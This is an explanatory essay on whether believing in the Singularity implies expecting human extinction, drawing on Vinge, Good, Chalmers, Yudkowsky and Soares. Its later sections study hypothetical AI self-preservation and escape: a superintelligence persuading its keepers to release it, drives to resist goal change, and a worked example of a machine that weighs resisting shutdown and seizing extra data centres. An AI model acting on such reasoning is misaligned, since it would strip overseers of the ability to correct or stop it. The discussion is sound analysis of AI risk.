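# Does believing in the Singularity commit a person to expecting human extinction?

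## What is the Singularity, and what counts as being committed to a belief?

The technological Singularity is a predicted period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technology, and technology changes the world faster than humans can follow. Most people who expect it think that artificial intelligence (AI) will bring it about. Some of them also expect superintelligent machines to kill everyone, and the two beliefs are easy to confuse. Whether believing in the Singularity commits a person to expecting human extinction depends on what "Singularity" and "committed to a belief" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

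Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present use. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and wrote about it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) spread the idea. In it, Vinge expected the creation of beings with greater than human intelligence and listed four ways this could happen: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

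The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" decades earlier, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. Vinge took him to mean ordinary progress that had become very fast. Vinge himself saw superhuman minds as the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without them the world would only get more technical riches than it could properly absorb.

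A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human mind running on faster hardware, from strong superhumanity, which would differ from human intelligence in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed might not reach one human insight even after a thousand years of a dog's life. He warned against picturing superintelligence as the weak form and thought the strong form was the better guide to the world after the Singularity.

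An intelligence explosion is a feedback process that ends in superintelligence. The statistician I. J. Good described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

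Some philosophers use "singularity" for this process alone. Chalmers (2010) does so in *The Singularity*, whether or not the machines' speed also increases toward infinity. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he defines it as a rapid increase to far more than human intelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Muehlhauser (2012) requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans.

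The process could be gradual. Researchers call the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff", which is hard if sudden and soft if gradual. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, cites Paul Christiano, a researcher who predicts a slow takeoff but still thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely.

None of these definitions specifies what happens to people. The philosopher David Thorstad comes closest. He describes the singularity as a discontinuity in history beyond which human fate depends largely on how humans interact with artificial agents, but this leaves open whether humans survive.

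### Three schools under one name

By 2007, "Singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, sorted its users into three schools of thought. Yudkowsky (2007) gave each school a core claim and a strong claim that goes further.

The core claim of the accelerating change school is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, which means people are mistaken to expect only about as much change as they have already seen in their own lives. Change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim is that the curves are smooth and typically exponential, so a forecaster can say with fair precision when a new technology, including AI, will arrive. LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, gives as examples Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number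 of transistors on a chip), gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. Yudkowsky lists the school's advocates as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who puts the Singularity in 2045, the futurist John Smart and, with a question mark, the writer Alvin Toffler.

Vinge is the only advocate listed for the event horizon school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technological and social progress so far, that technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and that the result will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after superhuman minds appear is absolutely unpredictable. The argument is an analogy with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. A person would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move, and would likewise have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would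 do. Yudkowsky regards the event horizon as the original meaning of "Singularity".

The third school is the intelligence explosion, whose advocates are Good and Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is Good's feedback loop. Yudkowsky extends the loop to people, arguing that humans with brain–computer interfaces would probably use their added intelligence to design better interfaces. In the strong claim, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single first step leads to ten improvements in all and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements. Research would then move at the pace of transistors instead of neurons, and superintelligence would arrive before the process met any physical limit.

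Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of the world in 2099. This contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, because the forecaster is trying to predict what a smarter mind will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because progress would leave the old curve once faster minds took over the research. Those two claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out, because anyone who says that intelligence will surge until it reaches physical limits is making a prediction about a period that is supposed to be unpredictable.

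It matters which school a person belongs to. Someone who accepts the strong event-horizon claim has no grounds for confidence that humans will die out or that they will survive. The chess analogy for this claim is weaker than it looks, because a spectator who could not predict Deep Blue's next move could still bet sensibly on the winner. Someone who accepts the strong claim of accelerating change can predict when the Singularity will happen, but that does not tell them how it will turn out.

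Yudkowsky was harshest about a fourth meaning, which he called "apocalyptism". He described someone who reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity, learns none of the three theses, and concludes that some crazy nerds expect a huge, unspecified event and that this is geek religion. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) had already made a similar joke, speaking of "the Rapture for nerds", as the SF Encyclopedia notes. In Christian belief the Rapture carries the faithful to heaven, so people who made this joke were not accusing Singularity believers of expecting everyone to die.

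### From believer to activist

Mark Plus was a member of the Extropians, a group that hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. In 1991 he coined the word "Singularitarian" to mean a person who believes the concept of a Singularity, whatever that person hopes or plans.

Yudkowsky wanted a movement, so he asked Plus for ownership of the word "Singularitarian", and Plus granted it, as he recalled in a passage that the Alignment Forum quotes. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) then announced a mailing list with restricted membership. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined the word's ending to mean "advocate of" instead of "believer in", and "Singularity" to mean the event instead of the idea. It defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and who works to that end. Yudkowsky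 graded this effort at 25% for helping when a chance came along, 50% for seeking chances out and 80% for full-scale planning.

People seldom work for what they think will be a disaster, so the activist sense implies that the activist expects a good outcome, at least if somebody guides the event. *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document from before the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, makes a safeguard part of the goal by specifying that the Singularity that Singularitarians pursue includes at least one transhuman powerful enough to prevent catastrophe.

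Yudkowsky did not, however, require a Singularitarian to think that humans would live through the Singularity, only to find it desirable. A Singularitarian could believe that it would "exterminate humanity and go on to better things", provided they expected to die with everybody else. Yudkowsky called this case the "Shiva-Singularity" and thought dying that way was less pointless than dying of old age. He himself hoped for endless growth for every human being. So in 2000, the most demanding sense of "Singularitarian" covered both people who expected paradise and people who expected extinction. Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, and he changed his mind about where superintelligence leads if nobody guides it.

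The word "Singularitarian" did not keep its activist meaning. Kurzweil called himself a Singularitarian in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), using the word for his own vision of technology improving the world. Others, according to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, apply it to anyone who predicts a Singularity, which is close to Plus's original meaning. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the first activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians". In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, the writer, who has the word on his business card, uses it for a set of views about artificial general intelligence, which is AI without the narrow limits of existing systems.

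The use of "Singularity" has changed in a similar way. *The Singularity Wars* recounts how the Singularity Institute sold the name to Singularity University, a teaching venture, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky told his readers to forget the word. AISafety.info reports that it is no longer used much by researchers in AI alignment, the current name for making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Heads of AI companies have started using it instead. In July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the world was already in the singularity.

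The question about extinction concerns believers in the 1991 sense, people who think the Singularity will happen. An activist also has a view about whether it is desirable, but expecting the Singularity does not by itself imply that view.

### Three kinds of commitment

One belief can commit a person to another by logic. Anyone who believes that a figure is a square is committed to its having four sides, even if he has never counted them. Belief in the Singularity would entail belief in extinction only if there were no coherent story, however unlikely, in which the Singularity comes and humans survive. Vinge briefly described such a story, about a world full of "benevolent gods", although he doubted that competition would allow machines to be so obedient. Without entailment, anyone arguing from the Singularity to extinction needs a further premise, which other believers in the Singularity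 can reject.

The claim may instead be that the Singularity makes extinction probable, though not certain. This can mean either that it raises the probability of extinction or that it makes extinction more likely than not, and people often switch between these meanings when they argue. Chest pain raises the probability of a heart attack, yet most people with chest pain are not having one. Similarly, a person may think the Singularity makes extinction several times more likely than it would otherwise be, and still think humans will probably survive. That person does not *expect* extinction, because expecting it means thinking it more likely than not.

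A belief can also commit a person to act. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and someone who gives extinction a small chance may still be obliged to work against it. Someone who was sure of extinction but saw no way to affect it would have nothing to do. Expecting extinction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a duty to prevent it. Yudkowsky made the related point in the *Principles* that someone who looks forward only to enormous economic growth should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who looks forward to private paradises for uploaded minds (minds moved from brains to computers).

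### Extinction, catastrophe and the arithmetic

Human extinction here means the death of all humans without human descendants. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting loss of control over the future. Vinge had such outcomes in mind when he wrote that "physical extinction may not be the scariest possibility". He pointed to the ways humans treat animals, and imagined minds of roughly human level embedded in larger systems, some of them so single-minded that a person like that would now be put in a mental hospital.

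Human extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, but not the only kind, so existential catastrophe must be at least as probable as extinction. A person could consistently estimate that, if the Singularity happens, the probability of extinction is 5% and the probability of existential catastrophe is 25%. Two people could share both estimates and still appear to disagree if one cited the first figure and the other cited the second.

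Let S stand for the Singularity and E for human extinction, both within some fixed period such as this century. The period is necessary because the universe will not stay habitable forever, and with no deadline extinction becomes far harder to rule out. P(E|S) is the conditional probability of extinction, that is, how likely a person thinks extinction is, supposing that the Singularity happens. The total probability is then:

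P(E) = P(E|S) × P(S) + P(E|not S) × P(not S)

Two people could agree that the Singularity has a probability of 0.9 and that extinction without it has a probability of 0.01, but disagree about the probability of extinction if the Singularity happens. The first might put it at 0.05 and the second at 0.95.

First person: 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.046, or 4.6%

Second person: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.856, or 85.6%

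Both people firmly believe in the Singularity, but only the second expects extinction. The first does accept the weaker of the two claims about probability, because they think the Singularity raises the chance of extinction from 1% to 5%. With the other numbers unchanged, a believer would consider extinction more likely than not only if they put the probability of extinction given the Singularity above about 55%. The first person still has reason to act, since a 4.6% chance that all of the roughly eight billion people alive die amounts to an expected loss of 368 million lives.

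By the same formula, if both people raise their probability of the Singularity from 0.5 to 0.9, the first person's probability of extinction rises from 3% to 4.6%, and the second person's from 48% to 85.6%. The size of the increase depends on the gap between P(E|S) and P(E|not S), and evidence that AI is advancing quickly does not by itself show how wide that gap is.

Believing in the Singularity can also lower a person's estimate of the risk of extinction. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought that a war fought with nanotechnology was the leading danger to the species, and that creating the Singularity quickly was its best chance of survival. Good had opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A person with views like these might put the probability of extinction at 30% with the Singularity and 60% without it. If that person's confidence in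 the Singularity rises from 50% to 90%, their overall probability of extinction falls from 45% to 33%.

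## Does the argument for the Singularity say that humans will be harmed?

Believers in the Singularity rarely set out their reasons as premises and a conclusion. Chalmers did so in 2010, hoping to make anyone who rejected the Singularity say which step they thought was wrong. Setting out the steps also lets readers check whether any of them concerns the fate of humans.

Chalmers separates three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his name for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

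1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, then absent defeaters AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, then absent defeaters AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban on research or a lack of interest could each do this. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would be true whatever happened.

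### The support for each premise

Chalmers expects AI mainly because he thinks people will learn to emulate brains, that is, to simulate them closely enough to reproduce their patterns of behaviour. He takes the brain to be a machine, a system of parts that obey laws, and thinks people can in time simulate any such machine. Some philosophers reply that an emulated brain might lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

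Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, humans, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence may have evolved only a few times in the universe, by extraordinary luck, and that anyone who wonders about it must be a product of that luck. Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly for this reason.

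The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. Neither is brain emulation, since a more exact copy of a brain is not a more intelligent brain. But programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Chalmers thinks the first AI will come either from an extendible method like these or from a method that helps people find one.

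The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's feedback loop, and it needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth is more than 100 times as intelligent as the humans who began the process. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity, but he finds the thesis plausible. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important.

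Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions are implausible and that Chalmers's defence of them fails. If Thorstad is right, people have less reason to believe in the Singularity, but his objection is not evidence about whether humans would survive it.

### Capability without a forecast

The argument's conclusion is that there will be superintelligence. This implies little about whether humans will be harmed. Chalmers lists capacities that might come with intelligence, including doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. Most of these do not amplify themselves, so they will grow explosively only if they correlate with a capacity that does, such as programming ability. He finds such a correlation more plausible for science than for happiness, though he adds that better designers might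 at least be better at creating happy systems.

Even if all of these capacities did explode, machines would become much better at both killing people and keeping them alive. Being able to do something does not imply a tendency to do it. Surgeons know more than most people about how to kill a patient, but patients do not usually see that knowledge as a reason to expect to be killed.

Extinction appears in the argument among the defeaters, the things that could prevent the Singularity. Chalmers could not rule out that a global war or a nanotechnology accident would end technological progress before anyone built AI+, or that artificial systems would cause such a disaster themselves. If a disaster like this killed everyone early enough, the Singularity would never happen.

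Chalmers leaves open whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad. He thinks ending disease and poverty would clearly be good and destroying all sentient life would clearly be bad. Other outcomes are harder to judge, partly because what is good for particular people can differ from what makes a better world. Replacing humans altogether with nonhuman systems would plausibly be bad for humans, but someone who thinks the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity could argue that it would improve the world.

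Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, likewise separate the question of whether an intelligence explosion will happen from the question of whether it will harm humans. They review evidence that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that an explosion will follow. They then argue that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything humans value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. On their account, whether humans are harmed depends on whether the explosion is controlled.

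### Chalmers on wrong values

Chalmers makes one conditional prediction of harm. If a powerful AI+ or AI++ ever has the wrong values, he writes, "we can expect disaster (relative to our values) to ensue". The wrong values need not include a wish to hurt people. If a system valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, Chalmers would not expect humans to survive in the long run. If it valued human life only as one example of conscious or intelligent life, he thinks humans' chances of survival would be unclear at best.

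Vinge and Chalmers both argue that people could not reliably confine a badly motivated superintelligence. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman devices and use their results safely. In 1993 Vinge answered him by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. Chalmers considers building AI inside a simulated world. He argues that a system is useless unless people can observe it, and that observing it gives it a way to influence them. If it understands human psychology well enough, it can work out what to say to be released. He still recommends simulated worlds for early systems, which are easier to confine, but he thinks a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly do so.

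The economist Robin Hanson argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers worries that a system far more powerful than humans would have little incentive to obey their laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

A person who accepts all of this need not expect disaster, because the prediction applies only if the machines have the wrong values, and Chalmers does not say how likely that is. He thinks that machines based on human brains would probably share basic human values, and that designers of other machines would have at least some influence over their values, for instance through the behaviour they reward. He also thinks good values could be lost in a crisis, if saving the world required a powerful successor immediately and left no time to get its values right. He leans towards Hume's view that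 intelligence does not determine values, but he cannot rule out Kant's view, on which very intelligent machines might be moral.

"Disaster relative to our values" is also a wider category than extinction. Chalmers sees four possible places for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++:

- **Extinction:** there are no humans left.
- **Isolation:** humans go on living but have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one group or the other inhabits a virtual world.
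- **Inferiority:** humans share a world with the machines and have some dealings with them, as lesser beings.
- **Integration:** humans become superintelligent themselves, by enhancing their brains or by emulating them and then enhancing the emulations.

Chalmers prefers integration. He compares isolation to a culture that blinds itself to progress elsewhere, and doubts that inferiority could work when the machines think so much faster. Isolation or inferiority could be an existential catastrophe even if every human stayed alive, provided it was permanent and bad enough. Integration would probably mean eventually giving up the biological brain, so whether it counts as survival depends partly on whether a person can survive uploading.

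If even one alternative to extinction is coherent, the Singularity does not entail extinction. But the list of four options does not show that extinction is unlikely. The options need not be equally likely, just as a lottery ticket is not equally likely to win or lose.

### Good's proviso

Chalmers begins his paper with a quotation from Good that ends with the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make. In Good's 1965 paper, the sentence goes on to add a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out that these words are often omitted.

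Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the machine's skill at designing machines, whether or not it was docile. He required docility only for the machine to be the last invention people need to make, because docility affects whether they can safely leave the inventing to it. He did not assume that people would know how to control the machine, because the machine was supposed to tell them. This arrangement is fragile, since a machine that was not docile would have no reason to give honest instructions. In a passage that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, Good found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction.

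He was the first person to describe the explosion, and he had said more bluntly in a 1959 lecture at IBM that it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He said the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, credits this lecture with both the idea of an intelligence explosion and the idea that machines need human-friendly goals.

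Good later became a pessimist. The opening sentence of his 1965 paper said that human survival depended on building such a machine early. According to Barrat's book, which Roanoke College quotes in course material, he came to think that "survival" in that sentence should be replaced by "extinction". *Existential risk from AI*, an encyclopedia article, gives a longer version, which dates the original sentence to the Cold War and says that he now "suspects" the change is needed. It adds that he thought people were lemmings, and that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

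This is a second-hand report of a suspicion, so it is weak evidence that humans will die out. International competition is a reason to think that nobody will hold the machines back, but it does not explain why machines that had taken over would kill everyone, and the quoted passage gives no other reason. Turing had also said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, but that is not a prediction that humans will die.

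Good's change of mind is more useful as evidence about the argument. He still expected the machines to be built, and changed only his view of whether people could control them.

### Vinge and the end of the human era

Vinge quoted Good's sentence, including its proviso, but complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He thought people could no more use such a machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people.

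Vinge also wrote, according to EncycloSearch's summary of his essay, that the Singularity would signal the end of the human era. This need not mean that humans die out, although the phrase is easy to read that way, especially in Barrat's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*. People still sail, for example, even though the age of sail has ended. Vinge describes the change as the passing of humankind from "center stage", after which beings other than ordinary humans decide what happens.

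Vinge calls physical extinction "one possibility". He borrows an example from Drexler that does not require a hostile machine. If nanotechnology could do everything that citizens do, governments might decide that they no longer needed citizens.

In the best outcome Vinge can imagine, humans would become their own successors, and those who chose to stay unaltered would be treated kindly, perhaps with the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. People might live as long as the universe could be made to last. Vinge expects the human era to end in this outcome as well as in the worst one, so a person can agree with him that it will end without having an opinion on whether humans will die.

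His claim that the Singularity is inevitable has the same limit, because it covers only the arrival of superhuman minds. He thought that if the Singularity could happen it would, since any government that forbade an advance in automation would only ensure that somebody else got it first. Yet he also thought that people could influence what happened next through their freedom to "establish initial conditions", as a small push can determine where an avalanche starts. He hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer, but could not show that it was, and he admitted that perhaps nobody would know which way to push.

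### Can anyone predict what a superintelligence would do?

Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and that their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable. The strong event horizon claim is that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence will do. If that is right, nobody has good grounds to be confident that it will be disastrous for humans or that it will be good for them.

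The usual reply is that a spectator could predict that Deep Blue would win at chess without predicting its moves. By the same reasoning, people might know that they would lose to a superintelligence without knowing how.

This reply refutes the claim that nothing about a superior mind is predictable. But the spectator knows not only that Deep Blue is skilled, but also that IBM built it to win and that in chess one player's win is the other's loss. The prediction depends on all three facts. A father who is far stronger at chess than his six-year-old daughter may well lose to her, because he wants her to enjoy the game.

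For the reply to apply to superintelligence, it must therefore also be true that the machine is pursuing some goal and that achieving it is incompatible with human survival. Let *q* be the probability that a superintelligence has such a goal, and *w* the probability that it achieves that goal if it has one. Leaving aside other causes of death, the probability of extinction given the Singularity is *q* × *w*. The chess analogy supports a high value for *w*, say 0.95, but is not evidence about *q*. With that value of *w*, the probability of extinction is 9.5% if *q* is 0.1 and 85.5% if *q* is 0.9.

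The same reasoning can support hope. Chalmers observes that if superintelligent systems share human values, they will presumably be able to make the world accord with those values. A person who was confident that the systems would share human values could predict a good future without foreseeing the steps towards it, just as a patient can trust a good doctor without knowing what the treatment will be.

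Knowing nothing about a superintelligence's goals is not enough reason to expect extinction, because the odds depend on what one counts. Survival looks hopeless if one counts the ways it could arrange matter, since very few of them contain living humans, but extinction is only one possibility among several if one counts Chalmers's four options. Ignorance gives no reason to prefer either count. Justifying the gloomier one would require knowing something about how machines come to have goals.

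### Doom through the simulation argument

The philosopher Jesse Prinz tried to argue from the Singularity to doom in one of the 26 responses to Chalmers's paper published by the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. By Chalmers's count, about four responses wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, another eleven or so were sympathetic, three (including Prinz's) were mildly sceptical, and about seven rejected it. The physicist Frank Tipler, one of the four enthusiasts, called his response *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, according to the journal's contents on Ingenta Connect. Prinz's title is almost the reverse of Tipler's.

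Prinz (2012), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, claims that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, it would follow that the singularity already exists, and that if it already exists, we are doomed. The route runs through Bostrom's simulation argument. In its original form this argument offers three alternatives: almost no civilisations reach the stage at which they could simulate their ancestors, or almost none that reach it care to do so, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. As Chalmers reconstructs Prinz's case, it has these steps:

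1. If a singularity is likely, one has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings have created a great many simulated people.
2. Simulated people far outnumber unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated.
3. If we went on to create AI++, we would threaten the beings who simulate us.
4. They will therefore probably destroy us before we get that far.

Chalmers has some sympathy with the simulation argument, but he does not accept that it implies our destruction. He expects superintelligent beings to run millions of simulated universes at once, leaving most of them unobserved and collecting statistics at the end. A superintelligence inside a simulation is most dangerous to the simulation's makers when they observe it, because it can then influence them. The makers might have ways to prevent leaks from the unobserved simulations. If so, they would have little reason to fear what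 their simulated people build.

Chalmers had considered something close to Prinz's worry. In a footnote to the 2010 paper, he suggested that the makers of a simulation should decide what to do about the minds inside it when those minds begin to design systems as intelligent as themselves. He noted that if we are simulated, we might be near that point. But he thought it more likely that we would be in one of billions of simulations running unattended.

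His answer deals with makers who destroy a simulation out of fear. It offers less reassurance about makers who might shut one down after a short time simply because they have finished with it. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, argues that anyone who thinks we are simulated should take seriously the possibility that the simulation is small or brief, and that our existence then depends on contingencies beyond our control. That danger would exist even if no one on Earth ever built an intelligent machine.

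The probabilities are also too low to make extinction the expected outcome. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports that Bostrom has put the chance that we live in a simulation at about 20%, and Chalmers at roughly 25%. Even if every simulated civilisation were destroyed, the probability of extinction in the way Prinz describes would be no more than about 25%, using Chalmers's figure.

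The larger problem with using the argument against believers in the Singularity is that, in Prinz's story, our makers rather than our machines kill us, and they do it before we reach superintelligence. Extinction therefore takes the place of our own Singularity. Chalmers could accept this outcome without giving up any of his premises, because a catastrophe of that kind is one of his defeaters. He said much the same about Prinz's other suggestion, that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might kill off humans first. Perhaps they would, he replied, but absent such defeaters there would still be a singularity.

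## What must be added to reach extinction?

Prinz's route to doom through the simulation argument is unusual. Most people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone start from the machines, and add six claims about them and the people who build them:

1. **Intelligence does not fix goals.** A superintelligent machine could want almost anything (the orthogonality thesis).
2. **Goals come out wrong by default.** Unless its developers first solve a hard problem, the machine will not want what they meant it to want.
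3. **Wrong goals give the machine reasons to take resources and resist correction.**
4. **The machine can prevail.** If humans oppose it, they lose.
5. **Correction comes too late.** People fail to find and fix the fault while they still can.
6. **Nobody holds back.** Somebody builds and uses the machine despite the danger.

Belief in the Singularity supports only some of the claims needed to expect extinction. A believer thinks that somebody will build superintelligence, but may expect them to wait until they can do it safely. A believer can also fairly easily accept that the machine could prevail over humans, since a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning and strategy. Claims about the machine's goals and whether people could correct it need separate support.

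Someone who rejects even one of these claims can usually resist the argument. For example, a believer who thinks good goals are easy to instil can agree that machines could defeat humanity and still not expect them to try. The orthogonality thesis removes one reason for hope, that a clever enough machine would become good, but it does not by itself show that any machine's goals will be bad.

Even if all six claims are true, they imply only that there will be a machine humans cannot stop. Such a machine could win and leave people alive, as human conquerors have usually done. Anyone who predicts extinction must also explain why humans could not survive the machine's plans.

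### Different goals, same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard reason for thinking that a machine could be dangerous even if its goal had nothing to do with people. Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems would have drives to improve themselves, keep their goals from being changed, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, though he allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a talk on the same argument, Omohundro (2009) claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on a particular architecture as it learned and improved itself.

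In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into what he called instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, because those means make success more likely across a wide range of goals and situations.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can over the next ten years. It runs in one data centre and produces a trillion digits a year. Its owners intend to switch it off after two years. If it lets them, it will finish with 2 trillion digits. If it stops them, it will finish with 10 trillion. If it spends the first year gaining control of nine more data centres and then runs all ten for nine years, it will finish with 90 trillion. The machine would calculate fewer digits if it were switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though it doesn't fear death or resent its owners. The same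 would be true if its goal were to sew as many mosquito nets as possible to protect children from malaria.

Whether the machine rebels depends on its chance of success. Suppose the owners would switch it off at once if it tried and failed to seize the data centres, leaving it with nothing. The attempt is still worth more to the machine than obedience if the probability of success is above 2/90, or about 2.2%. Below that, it gains more by obeying and waiting for a better opportunity. Good behaviour from a weak machine is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave if it could win.

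The example assumes that the machine has an ambitious, long-term goal. If it wanted only 2 trillion digits, it would have them by the time its owners switched it off, and it would have little reason to resist. If it cared only about today's digits, a year spent seizing data centres would be wasted. Instrumental convergence is a strong consideration for agents with ambitious, long-term goals, and a much weaker one for others. The machine's goals must therefore differ from what the developers intended in a way that makes power worth having, and a slight difference is not enough by itself.

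A reason can also be outweighed by another reason. Most shop assistants would be richer if they emptied the till, but few do, and not only because they fear the police. A machine that valued digits of pi but cared more about its owners' consent would leave the other data centres alone. Instrumental convergence shows that the machine needs this second value, but does not show how hard it is to instil.

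### Catastrophe by default

Muehlhauser and Salamon gave an early version of the case that making superintelligence safe is very hard. They compared humans facing superintelligence to the apes who watched humans invent farming, science and guns and then take over the planet. Humans would be in no position to negotiate with machines that surpassed them in manufacturing, science, social skill and strategy, just as chimpanzees cannot negotiate with humans. A digital mind could also copy itself, edit itself and run on more hardware. More intelligence would not correct its goals, because a machine judges any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has. Unless someone designs the machine specifically to preserve what humans value, it may destroy those things, including humans, as a side effect.

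The two writers used "by default" to describe what happens if nobody does the special work of designing a machine's goals. They wanted people to do that work, and if people do, the default outcome need not follow.

The strongest popular case that people will not do the work in time is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They hold that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

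Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how developers make modern AI. Developers do not write down its goals, but adjust billions of numbers they do not understand until the system behaves well in training. Training therefore selects for behaviour, and many different sets of goals could produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans nevertheless use contraception and sweeten their drinks with sucralose, which contains almost no usable energy. Someone who knew only the selection pressure would not have predicted either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have preferences just as strange from its makers' point of view.

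They then argue that almost no strange preference is best satisfied by a world full of healthy, free humans. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that people tend to die as a side effect if machines do not care about them at all and use the world's resources for their own ends. For instance, enough power stations and computers would make the planet too hot for people to survive. This argument supplies the missing step from a machine winning to everyone dying.

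Yudkowsky and Soares also explain why developers could not simply learn from their mistakes. Developers can study only machines too weak to take over, but they need to know how a machine will behave once it is strong enough. The first serious error with such a machine would leave nobody to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers cannot reach a probe after launch, and probes often fail even though engineers understand them far better than anyone understands an AI.

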